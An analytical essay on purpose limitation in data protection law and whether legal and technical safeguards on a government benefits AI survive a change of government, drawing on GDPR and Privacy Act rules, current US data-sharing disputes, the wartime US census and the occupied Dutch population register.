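# Can technical safeguards keep government benefit AI to its purpose after a change of government?

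## What purpose limitation requires and who can lift it

Purpose limitation bars whoever collects personal data for one stated purpose from using it for an incompatible one. It is a core principle of European data protection law, and the United States has applied a version of it to federal agencies since the Privacy Act of 1974.

The rule matters a good deal to agencies that pay welfare benefits. They need names, addresses, incomes, family ties and often immigration status to decide who qualifies, and people supply these details because they need the help. The same records would be very useful to an immigration service or a police force. Agencies increasingly use AI to read them, and engineers can build limits on use into the AI and the databases around it, but those limits may not survive a successor government. A successor government here means whoever controls the agency after an election,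 an emergency, an occupation or a seizure of power. It may want to repurpose the system, which means using the data, the model or the whole installation for a different purpose.

In an invented case, an agency of an American state runs a language model, the benefits assistant, over the files of 400,000 households, which contain application forms, payslips, letters and caseworkers' notes. The assistant summarises each file, spots missing documents and suggests whether the household qualifies. Then the agency's leadership changes, and the new director asks for the addresses of all households with a member who lacks legal status. The director runs the agency and the agency owns the files, so the request involves no break-in.

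### The European rule

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later processing that is incompatible with those purposes. Processing for public-interest archiving, research or statistics counts as compatible, subject to safeguards. The duty falls on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. For a European version of the benefits assistant, that would normally be the benefits agency.

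The GDPR has no definition of "incompatible". Article 6(4) instead gives the controller a list of things to weigh:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller
- the nature of the data
- the possible consequences for the person
- any safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes)

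The director's request seems clearly incompatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the data. Paying a family's rent has little to do with deporting one of its members, the family depended on the agency when it filled in the form, and the consequences would be very severe. Encryption would not be a safeguard here, because the director wants a readable address. Only the nature of the data is less clear. Immigration status is not one of the special categories that Article 9 protects most strictly, but health data are, and benefits files contain a lot of them.

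In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier call purpose limitation "rather toothless" in practice, partly because the organisations that want a new use assess its compatibility with the original purpose themselves. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) describe it more favourably, as a framework that permits changes of purpose only under narrow conditions. I don't think these accounts really conflict, because the conditions are narrow and the controller is the first to apply them.

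Under Article 6(4), a controller can also skip the weighing if the new use rests on the person's consent or on a law that protects one of the aims listed in Article 23(1). Those aims include national security, defence, public security, the prosecution of crime and "other important objectives of general public interest", such as taxation and social security. Article 23 itself lets a legislature restrict individual rights, such as the rights to see, erase or object to the use of one's data, and it allows restrictions on Article 5 only where Article 5 mirrors those rights. The rule on new purposes is in Article 6(4), which borrows Article 23's list of aims.

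A law that lifts purpose limitation must be a necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society, and judges can test whether it is. Under Article 23(2), a law that restricts rights must also specify, where relevant, its purposes, the categories of data, the safeguards against abuse and how long agencies may keep the records. Legislatures can also change the law that authorises the processing. When an agency processes data for a public task, Article 6(3) leaves it to national or EU law to lay down the basis for that task, and that law may name the bodies that can receive the data. A parliament that wanted the benefits agency to send addresses to the immigration service would start by amending the benefits law.

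Article 2(2)(d) of the GDPR excludes processing by competent authorities, such as the police, when they are preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. A benefits agency that hands its files to the police is not such an authority, so the GDPR should still govern the handover, even where it does not govern what the police do next.

Britain, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, has since rewritten the compatibility test. Section 71 of its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the purpose limitation articles. According to *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, an annex now lists reuses that organisations are to treat as compatible with the original purpose, whatever it was. Organisations also need no compatibility test for a reuse that the law authorises and that is necessary for one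 of several public interest objectives. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed a position that keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### The American rule

Under the Privacy Act (5 U.S.C. § 552a), a federal agency may not disclose a person's record from a system of records without that person's written request or consent, unless one of thirteen exceptions applies. A system of records is a set of files the agency searches by name or identifying number.

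The most flexible exception is the routine use. The Act defines it as a use "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected", so the American and European rules both depend on the word "compatible". To create one, the agency describes it in a system of records notice, the public statement of what personal records it holds and who may receive them. At least 30 days beforehand, it must publish the intended use and invite comments. It must also warn two committees of Congress and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agencies, of any significant change to the system, but none of them has to approve. An agency head can therefore authorize sending records somewhere new despite objections, and the only outside check on whether the new use is compatible is a lawsuit.

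Another exception covers law enforcement. The head of the requesting agency must ask in writing, name the enforcement activity and specify "the particular portion desired". That wording fits a request about known suspects better than a request for a whole caseload, though the Act sets no numerical limit. The disclosing agency must record what it disclosed and to whom, but it need not show the people concerned the entries for law enforcement disclosures.

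Two limits on the Act's reach matter for the benefits assistant. First, the Act defines an "individual" as a citizen or a lawful permanent resident, so a household member without legal status, the person the director is looking for, has no rights under it, even though a citizen child in the same file does. Second, the Act binds only federal agencies, so it covers a state's files only once a federal agency holds them in its own system. Until then, state law applies, along with the confidentiality rules of the federal programme that pays for the benefit. Tax returns have a separate, stricter confidentiality statute.

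Congress added rules for computer matching, the automated comparison of one set of records with another. Before an agency discloses records for a matching programme, it and the recipient must sign an agreement that states the purpose and legal authority, lists each data element and restricts further disclosure. The agreement goes to Congress and cannot take effect until 30 days later. It lasts at most 18 months and can be extended once, by a year. An agency may not cut off someone's benefit because of a match until it has checked the result, which it must generally do independently, and given the person a chance to contest it.

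These constraints are more specific than anything in the routine use exception, but for benefit records they cover only comparisons that check eligibility or compliance in a benefit programme, or that recover money owed to one. A comparison meant only to find people to deport appears to fall outside the definition. Oddly, the further a comparison strays from the purpose of the benefit, the fewer of these procedures apply to it. Whether it is allowed then depends on the consent rule and its exceptions.

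A president can't repeal any of this by order, but can change how agencies use the discretion it leaves them. *Executive Order 14243* (Trump, 2025), signed on 20 March 2025, told agency heads to eliminate "information silos". They were to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records, data and software systems to find waste, fraud and abuse. They had 30 days to rescind or modify guidance that impeded data sharing, review their system of records notices and recommend which to change. The order also demanded "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held in third-party databases. As written, it covers data from a federally funded benefits assistant that runs on a contractor's servers.

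Each of the order's main commands includes the words "to the maximum extent consistent with law", so the statutes remain in force, but the order removed the internal guidance and habits that had slowed sharing. Immigration enforcement does not appear in the order's text, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that it is a large part of the effect and that the order serves deportation goals at the expense of privacy. In December 2025 a member of Congress introduced *H.R. 6749*, a U.S. House bill to write the order into statute.

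Agencies have since used the notice procedure on a large scale. In April 2026 the US Department of Agriculture proposed, in a single notice, a new routine use for 12 systems of records to allow disclosures to the Treasury (USDA, 2026). The closest parallel to the benefits assistant involves Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a cash welfare programme for poor families with children. States run TANF and report data about recipients to the Administration for Children and Families, part of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). On 23 June 2026 that agency published a notice with a new routine use for the records.

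According to the State of New York's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which 24 other jurisdictions joined, the notice would let the agency send recipients' Social Security numbers, immigration status and other details to any public or private body it chooses, including the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law. The stated reason is to check that states comply with the programme's rules. The states argue that the statute does not give the agency this general policing role, that the new use is incompatible with the reason for collecting the data, and that nobody told families about it when they applied. They also expect eligible families to stop applying.

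Nonprofits sued the same day, objecting in their complaint that the notice also expands what the system holds by adding "verification information" from other government bodies (Make the Road States, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, filed similar comments, calling the notice too vague for the public to respond to and arguing that the agency had ignored the matching rules (EPIC, 2026). The argument about the matching rules may be harder to win than it looks, because the Act exempts matches that the Secretary of HHS performs to look for potential fraud, waste and abuse.

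Courts can undo a notice. In June 2026, Judge Sooknanan (2026) undid two that concerned Social Security and citizenship records. Congress can also make compatibility moot by authorizing the sharing in a statute. In a dispute over Medicaid data, the U.S. District Court (2025) for northern California found that an existing immigration statute "clearly authorized" the sharing of basic details such as addresses.

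### Binding the model as well as the data

All these rules apply to records about people. A trained model, by contrast, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, adjusted during training until the model performs a task well. If the developers anonymise the training data properly, the weights may contain nothing about any identifiable person, and the GDPR does not cover anonymous data.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier base their argument on this gap. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model to detect depression from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteered to help improve psychiatric care, but the hospital passes the model to an insurer, which runs it on people who phone to ask for a policy. Data protection law does not prevent the transfer. The GDPR applies once the insurer analyses a particular caller, but callers who refuse consent may get no insurance. In another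 version, the hospital shares the anonymised recordings and the insurer trains its own model.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose one purpose limitation for models and another for datasets. Under the first, a model could be trained, used and transferred only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Under the second, anyone who trains a model would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them. They published the proposal in a law journal in 2025, after a 2024 preprint.

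Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that reuse betrays the people who supplied the data, and that a public institution that loses their trust may find fewer volunteers next time. A model also gives its owner power over people who supplied no data. The depression detector works on any voice, so the patients' decision to take part affects the privacy of every later caller. Individual rights are a poor defence because the harm to each person is often small and hard to prove, and few people go to court over it. They conclude that the law should control the possession and circulation of the model, before anyone applies it to a particular person.

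Developers would assess in advance how others could use their model, including in ways they do not intend. If they found a high-risk use, they would have to register the model and its purpose with a supervisory authority, and the entry would go into a public database. The authority could forbid open publication and require hosted access instead, where the developer keeps the weights and lets approved users send queries.

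I suspect this rule would help less with the benefits assistant than with the depression detector. A detector has a rare skill learned from scarce data. But a language model that can read a benefits file can read almost anything, so a new leadership barred from using the assistant could buy another general-purpose model and use it on the same files. The rule would mainly restrict the use of whatever the agency had added, such as training on its own forms and abbreviations.

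A language model can read case files and work out people's legal status without the staff this used to require. At five minutes a file, reading 400,000 files takes about 33,000 hours, or nearly seventeen years of full-time work for one person. A hundred caseworkers would need two months, and some of them would refuse, stall or call a journalist. Legal status may not be in a searchable field, and caseworkers may have to infer it from a missing Social Security number or a remark in the notes. The labour involved used to protect people, whether or not anyone intended it to.

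A more basic objection, which applies to data rules as much as to model rules, is that when the government itself is responsible for the misuse, the authority that enforces the purpose belongs to the same state. The GDPR requires supervisory authorities to be independent, but each member state establishes its own. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier count states among the actors who accumulate power through models, and their proposal partly answers the objection. It would give oversight to the AI Office of the European Commission, which no single member state controls. That could restrain a new government in one member state, but it would do nothing about a change at the level of the Union, and the United States has no comparable body above the federal government.

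### What a new leadership takes over

Legal authority passes to the new leadership first, because it attaches to the office. The new director speaks for the controller, decides on purposes, signs notices and judges whether new uses of the data are compatible with the original purpose. Even the duty to build technical safeguards passes to the new leadership, since Article 25 of the GDPR places it on the controller.

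Administrator accounts are the technical counterpart. Every large computer system has a few accounts that can create users, change permissions and switch functions on or off. The director doesn't need to know how to use one, only to have the power to give orders to the person who does or to appoint someone else.

Most staff stay after a change of government, and they know where the data are and what the codes mean. The new leadership can instruct them, reassign them or, with varying difficulty, dismiss them. Under the Privacy Act, an official who discloses a record knowing that the law prohibits it commits a misdemeanour and can be fined up to $5,000. That gives employees a reason to refuse, but only until the leadership publishes a routine use that makes the disclosure look lawful.

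Contracts also carry over to a new government. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a company that processes data for an agency must act only on the agency's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. If the company thinks an instruction breaks the law, it must immediately tell the controller, in this case the director who gave the instruction. When the contract ends, the controller chooses whether the company deletes or returns the data. AI companies also publish usage policies, contractual terms on what customers may do with their models, which may conflict with the agency's instructions. A vendor can enforce these terms if it is willing to lose the customer.

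Finally, it matters who runs the hardware. If the agency runs the assistant on its own machines, the new leadership has the disks, the backups, the encryption keys and perhaps a copy of the model. If a vendor runs it in a data centre elsewhere, the leadership has a subscription that the vendor can cut off, though the leadership can usually still demand the data.

How much of this a successor government can use depends on how it came to power. After an election, the law and the courts remain in place. The new leadership has an undisputed right to give orders but must follow procedures such as the 30-day notice. In the United States, the state government that runs the benefits assistant and the federal government that pays for the benefits can also change hands separately.

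In an emergency, the same officials who promised confidentiality can withdraw it, often with the legislature's help, as when Congress lifted the confidentiality of the census during the Second World War. Safeguards designed against a hostile successor may be of little use here, because the officials who control them have changed their minds.

An occupying power takes over the buildings and registers without being bound by the law that governed them. Domestic courts and regulators may still exist but cannot give the occupier orders. The occupier depends on local staff to interpret the records, at least at first, and a vendor abroad can stop serving it.

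In a seizure of power, the new rulers come from within the country but have no lawful claim to office. Staff and vendors may not know for days or weeks whom to obey. Delay is more useful in this case than after an election, because a list of people that takes a month to produce may arrive too late for those who wanted it, or give the people on it time to leave.

### Four safeguards and three questions

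Engineers could protect the benefits assistant in four main ways. A trained refusal is the model's learned tendency to decline certain requests, such as a request for a list of households by immigration status. Access control uses software rules to limit which records each user may read or change, so that a caseworker can open the files assigned to her but nobody can search all 400,000. An audit log records who read, changed or exported which data, and when. Architectural separation keeps the data needed for another use from ever being in one place or under one authority. The agency might hold addresses, while a separate body checks immigration papers and returns only yes or no.

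Three questions help compare technical safeguards with the historical cases, some of which involve no computers: who had to cooperate for the use to change, whether the new leadership could command or replace them, and whether the safeguard prevented the change, delayed it or only revealed it. The answer to the second question often determines the answer to the third. If the director needs help only from an administrator on the agency's payroll, an access rule delays the change only until the director instructs or replaces that administrator. Prevention is the hardest result to establish, because a use that has not happened yet may still happen under the next director.

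The TANF dispute shows how these questions apply to a legal safeguard, the duty to publish a notice. Officials at the Administration for Children and Families had to write the new routine use, and their department could direct them. The states had already reported years of data, so it was too late to protect those records by refusing to cooperate. That left judges, whom the department could neither command nor replace. The notice appeared on 23 June 2026. HHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2026) delayed the effective date of the routine use, which the states' complaint gave as 11 August. On 28 September, the federal district court in Washington denied the states a preliminary injunction, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *TANF Data Sharing Threat* (2026). A federal judge in New York also declined to block the plan, because the nonprofits had not shown that recipients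 faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. Neither ruling is a final judgment on whether the notice is lawful. The duty to publish revealed the change and, on the states' dates, came with a seven-week delay.

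## The United States census in the Second World War

Benefits agencies collect data to make decisions about the people who supply it. The US Census Bureau collects data only to produce statistics, so in 1940 it could make a stricter promise, that nobody's answers would affect them personally. By August 1943 it had given the War Department tables showing where Japanese Americans lived, and had given the Treasury a list of names. Franklin Roosevelt was president throughout, so the census stayed with the government that had made the promise, unlike the Dutch population register, which passed to an occupying power.

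### What the Bureau promised in 1940

In his proclamation for the 1910 census, President Taft told Americans that the census had nothing to do with taxes, military service or the regulation of immigration, and that no one could "be harmed in any way" by answering. The same words appeared in later census proclamations, according to the Census Bureau's own history, *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*.

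At first the promise of confidentiality had little legal force. During the First World War, officials used individual answers from the 1910 census to pursue men who had not registered for the draft, on the grounds that the promise was made in a proclamation, not a law. In 1920 the Justice Department asked for citizenship answers from Toledo, Ohio, to use in deportation cases, and a government legal opinion left the decision to the census director.

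Congress tightened the rule in 1929. Under the new census law, the Census Bureau could use information "only for the statistical purposes for which it is supplied". It could publish nothing that identified a person or business, and only its sworn employees could see individual forms. The law also banned any use of the information "to the detriment" of the people it described. A year later another federal agency, the Women's Bureau, asked for the names, addresses and occupations of women in Rochester, New York. The Attorney General ruled that the Census Bureau could not release them, and the Census Bureau later refused similar requests from police and security agencies.

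### Tables of where people lived

Officials wanted figures on Japanese Americans even before the United States entered the war. In November 1941 John Franklin Carter, an adviser to Roosevelt, wrote a letter asking for a breakdown of the 1940 census results "right down to counties". The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer, who have done much of the archival work on this episode, quote the letter in *Before Pearl Harbor* (2023).

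Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and Census Bureau staff began to compile information on Japanese Americans within days. Early in 1942 the Bureau sent a statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to help the Army in California. It also duplicated the punch cards for Japanese Americans to produce tables faster than its normal publication schedule allowed, some for areas as small as a city block. A later director, Vincent Barabba, noted in a 1980 memo that a government report had called the 1940 census the most important single source of information for the removal of Japanese Americans. The government eventually held some 120,000 people in camps.

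The tables contained no names. Kenneth Prewitt, who ran the Bureau from 1998, explained in LAist's *Yes, The Census Bureau Helped Make Japanese American Internment Possible* that the Army used them to learn which blocks to go to. A hypothetical table for a neighbourhood of 1,200 people shows how useful that information is.

| Block | Residents | Residents of Japanese ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 3 |
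| B | 310 | 0 |
| C | 180 | 126 |
| D | 270 | 9 |
| E | 200 | 62 |

An officer who sends soldiers only to blocks C and E will find 188 of the 200 people he wants while leaving more than two thirds of the residents alone. He can skip block B. The three people in block A are probably one family, and a neighbour or the postman can point out the house. He can also use the table to check his work. If seven people from block D report for removal, he knows that two more from that block are missing.

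Removing names could not have prevented any of this. Adding small random errors to the counts, which statisticians call noise, would not have helped much either. An error of two or three would hide the family in block A but make no practical difference to block C. Merging the five blocks into one area would have worked better, because the officer would then know only that one resident in six had Japanese ancestry.

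In their 2006 article *Discussion*, Anderson and Seltzer call such tables "meso data", meaning counts for areas small enough that someone can use them to find and target a vulnerable group. Confidentiality law had concentrated on records of individuals, and statisticians had long regarded totals for large areas as fairly safe. Even if the benefits assistant were trained to refuse requests for the names of immigrants, it might still produce meso data by counting, street by street, the households in which someone has no Social Security number.

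It is unclear whether the tables broke the law of 1929. They identified no individual, so they seem to have complied with its rule on publication. But its ban on using information to people's detriment had no exception for tables, and the Army used these to remove people from their homes. In March 2000, Prewitt apologised for the Bureau's part. He left open whether staff had illegally revealed individual records, and said that the abuse would be inexcusable even if they had not.

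Hermann Habermann, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, argued in 2006 that some people always lose by government statistics, because governments use them to divide up money and services. Anderson and Seltzer accept this for ordinary budgeting, but reply that using a table to round people up has nothing to do with sharing out costs and benefits, and turns a statistical system into a surveillance system. Habermann also said the removal of Japanese Americans served the common good as the government of 1942 understood it. But even J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, thought at the time that nobody had made the security case for mass removal.

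### How Congress lifted the rule

The FBI had wanted individual census records since at least 1939. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, complained that the Census Bureau kept refusing his requests, including one in a case that involved a Japanese American. The Justice Department drafted a bill to open the records to the FBI and military intelligence, and the census director, William Lane Austin, led the opposition. The administration dropped the bill early in 1940 because it could have damaged the response to that year's census and was awkward in an election year.

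Once Roosevelt had won the election, his administration forced Austin to retire. Austin's successor, J.C. Capt, had handled political appointments for the 1940 census. Within days of taking over, Capt was working on a new bill to let defence agencies use individual returns. The bill passed the Senate in August 1941 but stalled in the House.

Four days after Pearl Harbor, Capt proposed that the president bypass the law with an executive order. That failed, and the budget director refused to put the change into the administration's war powers bill. Capt then arranged for the Commerce Secretary, who oversaw the Bureau, to send an amendment to the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, and the committee quickly approved it. The *New York Times* reported that officials wanted the data to help in "mopping up" people who had evaded the removal orders.

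The Second War Powers Act became law on 27 March 1942 (Anderson and Seltzer, *Statistical Confidentiality and Human Rights*). Section 1402 overrode every other law on the subject and let the Commerce Secretary give any record held by his department to any government agency whose head asked in writing, "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". The section remained in force until the end of March 1947 (Anderson and Seltzer 2009, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*). Congress then let it lapse, and the stricter rule of 1929 applied again.

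The Bureau's part in the lobbying is well documented. Capt's December memorandum survives in the Commerce Department's files, and Congress printed the letter containing his amendment. Anderson and Seltzer at first treated Dedrick as the main figure, but later found that he was following Capt's instructions. On 21 March 1942, six days before the Act became law, Capt telegraphed Dedrick to work "without being hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices".

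The confidentiality rule held back the FBI for about two and a half years. It depended on a census director who would refuse and a House that would not change the law. The administration replaced the director but could not command the House. Because of the war, the House then agreed to change the law, after which names could be disclosed lawfully.

### The Washington list

On 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked the Commerce Department for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, was investigating threats to Roosevelt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data*, one report concerned Juichi Uyemoto, who had reportedly said on a train to an internment camp in March 1942 that "we ought to have enough guts to kill Roosevelt". He was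 already in a mental hospital when Morgenthau made his request 17 months later.

The Census Bureau supplied a list of 79 people within seven days. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that the list gave their names, addresses, ages, sex, citizenship and occupations.

When Anderson and Seltzer published their work on the tables in 2000, drawing partly on the Bureau's own archives, they had only suggestive evidence that it had also released names. They later found stronger evidence outside the Bureau, in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, whose office handled letters between departments. The files held copies of Morgenthau's request and memos, marked with Capt's initials, confirming that the Bureau had complied. The National Archives' *World War II Japanese American Incarceration* also lists Morgenthau's letter among his papers at the Roosevelt Library. When the researchers presented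 the documents in March 2007, Prewitt told Scientific American that the evidence was convincing (*Confirmed*).

Nobody has established whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list, and the documents contain no sign of a similar list for another part of the country. Seltzer thought the seven-day reply suggested "a well-established path" and perhaps earlier disclosures. That is possible, but a request from one cabinet secretary to another about the president's safety might have moved quickly anyway. The business records are better evidence that sharing had become routine, with at least 31 agency requests in the first 96 days after Roosevelt issued the regulations for section 1402. The researchers also found references to five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, none about Japanese Americans.

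For decades the Bureau had said otherwise. A 1988 publication said that the War Department "could not obtain their names and addresses" from the 1940 census. In 2006 Habermann wrote that the Bureau had not violated the confidentiality provisions of the census law. In *Rejoinder*, Anderson and Seltzer (2009) call Habermann's claim "technically correct but misleading", because Congress had changed the provisions.

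Another former director, Kincannon (2009), in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*, objected to any suggestion of a cover-up and blamed poorly organised archives. But he acknowledged that two documents from December 1942 in the Bureau's archives list disclosures of individual records about both people and businesses. Anderson and Seltzer replied that they had not alleged an organised cover-up. They thought officials who disliked a disclosure had tended to say as little as possible about it, so their successors never learned of it.

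The wartime regulations included something like an audit log. Agencies had to send copies of requests "of a statistical character" to the Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that coordinated federal statistics. A list of names for the Secret Service was not statistical, so the rule did not cover the most intrusive disclosures. Agencies often ignored the requirement even where it applied. The Washington list became known after more than sixty years because a clerk outside the Bureau had kept copies.

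### Title 13 and its later challenges

In 1954 Congress moved the census rules into Title 13 of the United States Code, which still governs the Bureau. Title 13 limits individual answers to statistical use by sworn staff, and an employee who reveals them can face five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. In 1962 Congress extended the protection to the copies of census forms that companies keep, after the Supreme Court had ruled that regulators could demand them. In 1976 Congress removed most of the remaining authority to release individual answers, according to *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (Anderson, 2022). The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that even the Bureau's address lists were confidential.

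Census staff have had to defend the confidentiality rule in person. In August 1980, four FBI agents arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs with a warrant to seize completed forms for a fraud investigation. An employee argued that the warrant did not override the census law and alerted her superiors. Barabba eventually reached the FBI's director, and they agreed to put the forms in a room with two locks. The FBI held one key and a census official held the other, but only census staff could go in. The Bureau then checked the forms itself and gave the FBI a report without confidential details.

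Title 13 restricts the release of tables much less than the release of individual records. In 2004 the public learned that the Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security counts of people of Arab ancestry by postal code. Anderson and Seltzer date the handover to 2003, while a Bureau official dated it to 2002. The disclosure was lawful, and the Bureau said the figures were already public. Homeland Security said it needed the counts to decide which languages to use on airport signs, an explanation Anderson and Seltzer call "patently absurd". They say the real purpose is unknown.

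The lawsuits over Trump officials' access to other agencies' data had not implicated the Census Bureau by June 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025). In January 2026 the Bureau deleted a regulation that repeated the ban on using information from historical census records to anyone's detriment. The Census Project's *Rule Change on Furnishing Personal Census Data* (2026) explains that the deletion changed nothing in law because the ban remains in Title 13.

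A Commerce Department order of June 2026 has more practical effect. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the order bans noise in new statistical products and tells the Bureau to make data less detailed instead or, as a last resort, to withhold them. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reported that many data experts say this makes it harder, if not impossible, to protect individuals while publishing useful local figures. But reporting figures for larger areas would protect a group better than noise against the kind of harm done in 1942, provided the Bureau makes the areas large enough.

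In September 2026 the administration proposed to leave noncitizens without green cards out of the 2030 headcount, as reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. In October the watchdog group CREW objected to the accompanying plan to collect legal status through a census question or data-sharing agreements with other agencies. CREW had asked Homeland Security for its existing agreements with the Bureau, and the department said it could not identify any. To leave people out by legal status, the Bureau would have to find out or estimate people's status. If it did so household by household, it would hold the information that the director in the benefits example wants, but nationwide. Congress could open those records by amending Title 13.

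## Registers taken over by a new regime in the Netherlands and Afghanistan

The Germans who occupied the Netherlands in May 1940 took over a register with a card for every resident. The Taliban, who took Kabul on 15 August 2021, took over databases of fingerprints, iris scans and pay records. The old laws on what these records were for did not bind either regime. American officials needed an act of Congress before the Census Bureau could lawfully hand over names, but the Germans could issue their own orders. Any protection in the Netherlands or Afghanistan therefore had to come from the records themselves, the people who ran them, or someone outside the country.

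### The Dutch population register

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850. Unlike a census, which counts people on one day, these registers tracked them from address to address. *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (Methorst and Lentz, 1936) described such a register as a collection of "paper people" representing real ones, so that the authorities can look up whatever they want to know. H.W. Methorst ran the national statistics office, and J.L. Lentz was the inspector of the registers.

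In 1938 Dutch municipalities replaced their family cards with a card for each person. Residents had to report every move and marriage. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) quotes Methorst's boast that the system would follow people "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify local administration and help social research.

The cards also recorded membership of a Jewish congregation. At first the occupiers planned to copy these cards into a separate list, which would have required nothing from Jews. Lentz, who by then headed the inspectorate, objected on practical grounds. Nazi rules defined Jews by their grandparents, and tracing everyone's grandparents through the older registers would take years. He also expected the German security police to muddle the list. Tammes (2009) recounts in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* that the occupiers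 dropped the plan and made people register themselves.

An order of January 1941 gave everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent a month to report to the mayor and fill in a form with 20 questions. Lentz wrote the instructions. Very few people failed to report, partly because many assumed that the authorities could easily find the information anyway. Lentz's office checked the forms and sent corrections to 324 of the 526 municipalities that had submitted them.

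By late August 1941 the central register in The Hague had 160,820 entries, including 140,552 people whom the occupiers classed as Jews. In a report that year, Friedrich Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, recommended the register to the police and the courts, noting that its close link to the ordinary population register would keep the addresses up to date.

Clerks also fixed a tab to each Jewish person's card in the municipal register, according to Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register*. The identity cards that people had to carry from the summer of 1941 had a "J" on them if the holder was Jewish. Police could identify Jewish people in the street from these cards and find them at home using the register. In mid-1942 municipalities had to send five copies of a list of their Jewish residents, with exact addresses, to the office that organised the deportations.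 Trains to the death camps began to leave in July. Most victims either received a summons at their registered address or were at home when the police came for them.

Tammes found no municipality that sabotaged the registration. According to DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0*, a column about a biography of Lentz, he was neither an antisemite nor a convinced supporter of the occupiers, but wanted to build a very good system. Seltzer and Anderson likewise attribute his behaviour to professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism. The missing information on grandparents could have delayed the occupiers for years, but Lentz, the country's leading expert on the register, helped them find a way around it.

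### The attacks on the registers

Some Dutch people tried to destroy the records. In January 1943 a group carried off the register of the town of Wageningen in burlap sacks. One of them knew where the key to the cabinet was, according to the local history site Wageningen45.

The best-known attack came on 27 March 1943, when nine members of a resistance group went to the Amsterdam registry, most of them in police uniform. The group forged identity cards, which a check against the register could expose. They sedated the guards and left them in the grounds of the zoo next door. Then they emptied filing cabinets, poured benzene over the cards and set off explosives. Sympathetic firemen arrived late on purpose and used a lot of water.

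Only about 15 per cent of the records burned. TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* explains that many cards survived because they were packed tightly in their cabinets, though water ruined a few thousand more. Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* reports that the registry remained unusable for a long time and that civil servants in touch with the resistance used the disorder to slip in false entries. The Germans soon found the group behind the attack through an informer and shot twelve people that July.

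By the time of the attack, deportations had been going on for eight months, and the office in charge of them had its own lists. Burning the cards could do little to help people already on those lists, unless they had gone into hiding with forged papers.

Those papers could still fail a check against the inspectorate's receipts. It kept one for every identity card, with the holder's photograph and signature, at Kleykamp, a villa in The Hague. The villa had guards and a moat, and the resistance was too weak to storm it. The resistance requested a British bombing raid in December 1943, according to TracesOfWar's *Airraid on Kleykamp*. The Royal Air Force destroyed the building in April 1944, which made hiding and forgery much easier. Anne Frank House's *State Inspectorate of Population Registers* reports that the raid killed 59 employees, including some who had been secretly altering records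 to protect people.

### How much the register explains

About 73 per cent of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. At the Belgian rate, about 46,000 more people in the Netherlands would have survived.

Seltzer and Anderson consider the registration system critical. They argue that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and that the best explanation is that refugees avoided registering. The historian Hans Blom also gives great weight to the thorough Dutch bureaucracy, especially its almost complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards.

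Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, disputes much of this. He found no national difference in survival between German and Dutch Jews, and hardly anyone is known to have refused to register. His main argument is that survival varied between municipalities even though they all registered Jews in the same way. In Winschoten 12 per cent survived, compared with 25 per cent in Amsterdam, 52 per cent in Enschede and 67 per cent in Zeist. Survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German. Croes suspects that the ferocious hunt for people in hiding mattered more than historians had thought. The police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 hidden Jews in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium, although roughly similar numbers were in hiding.

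These figures show that registration did not make a person's death certain. The register may still have raised the death rate in both Winschoten and Zeist. The figures can't rule this out, because every Dutch town had a register.

Tammes made a wider comparison of 21 countries and territories that were occupied by Germany or allied with it. Places with less registration tended to have higher death rates, although the trend was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that mass murder did not need a register. In Lithuania and Ukraine, killing squads shot people near their homes, often after local people had identified the victims. The comparison is weaker evidence about western Europe, where the Germans mostly summoned people or collected them from their homes, then deported them by train.

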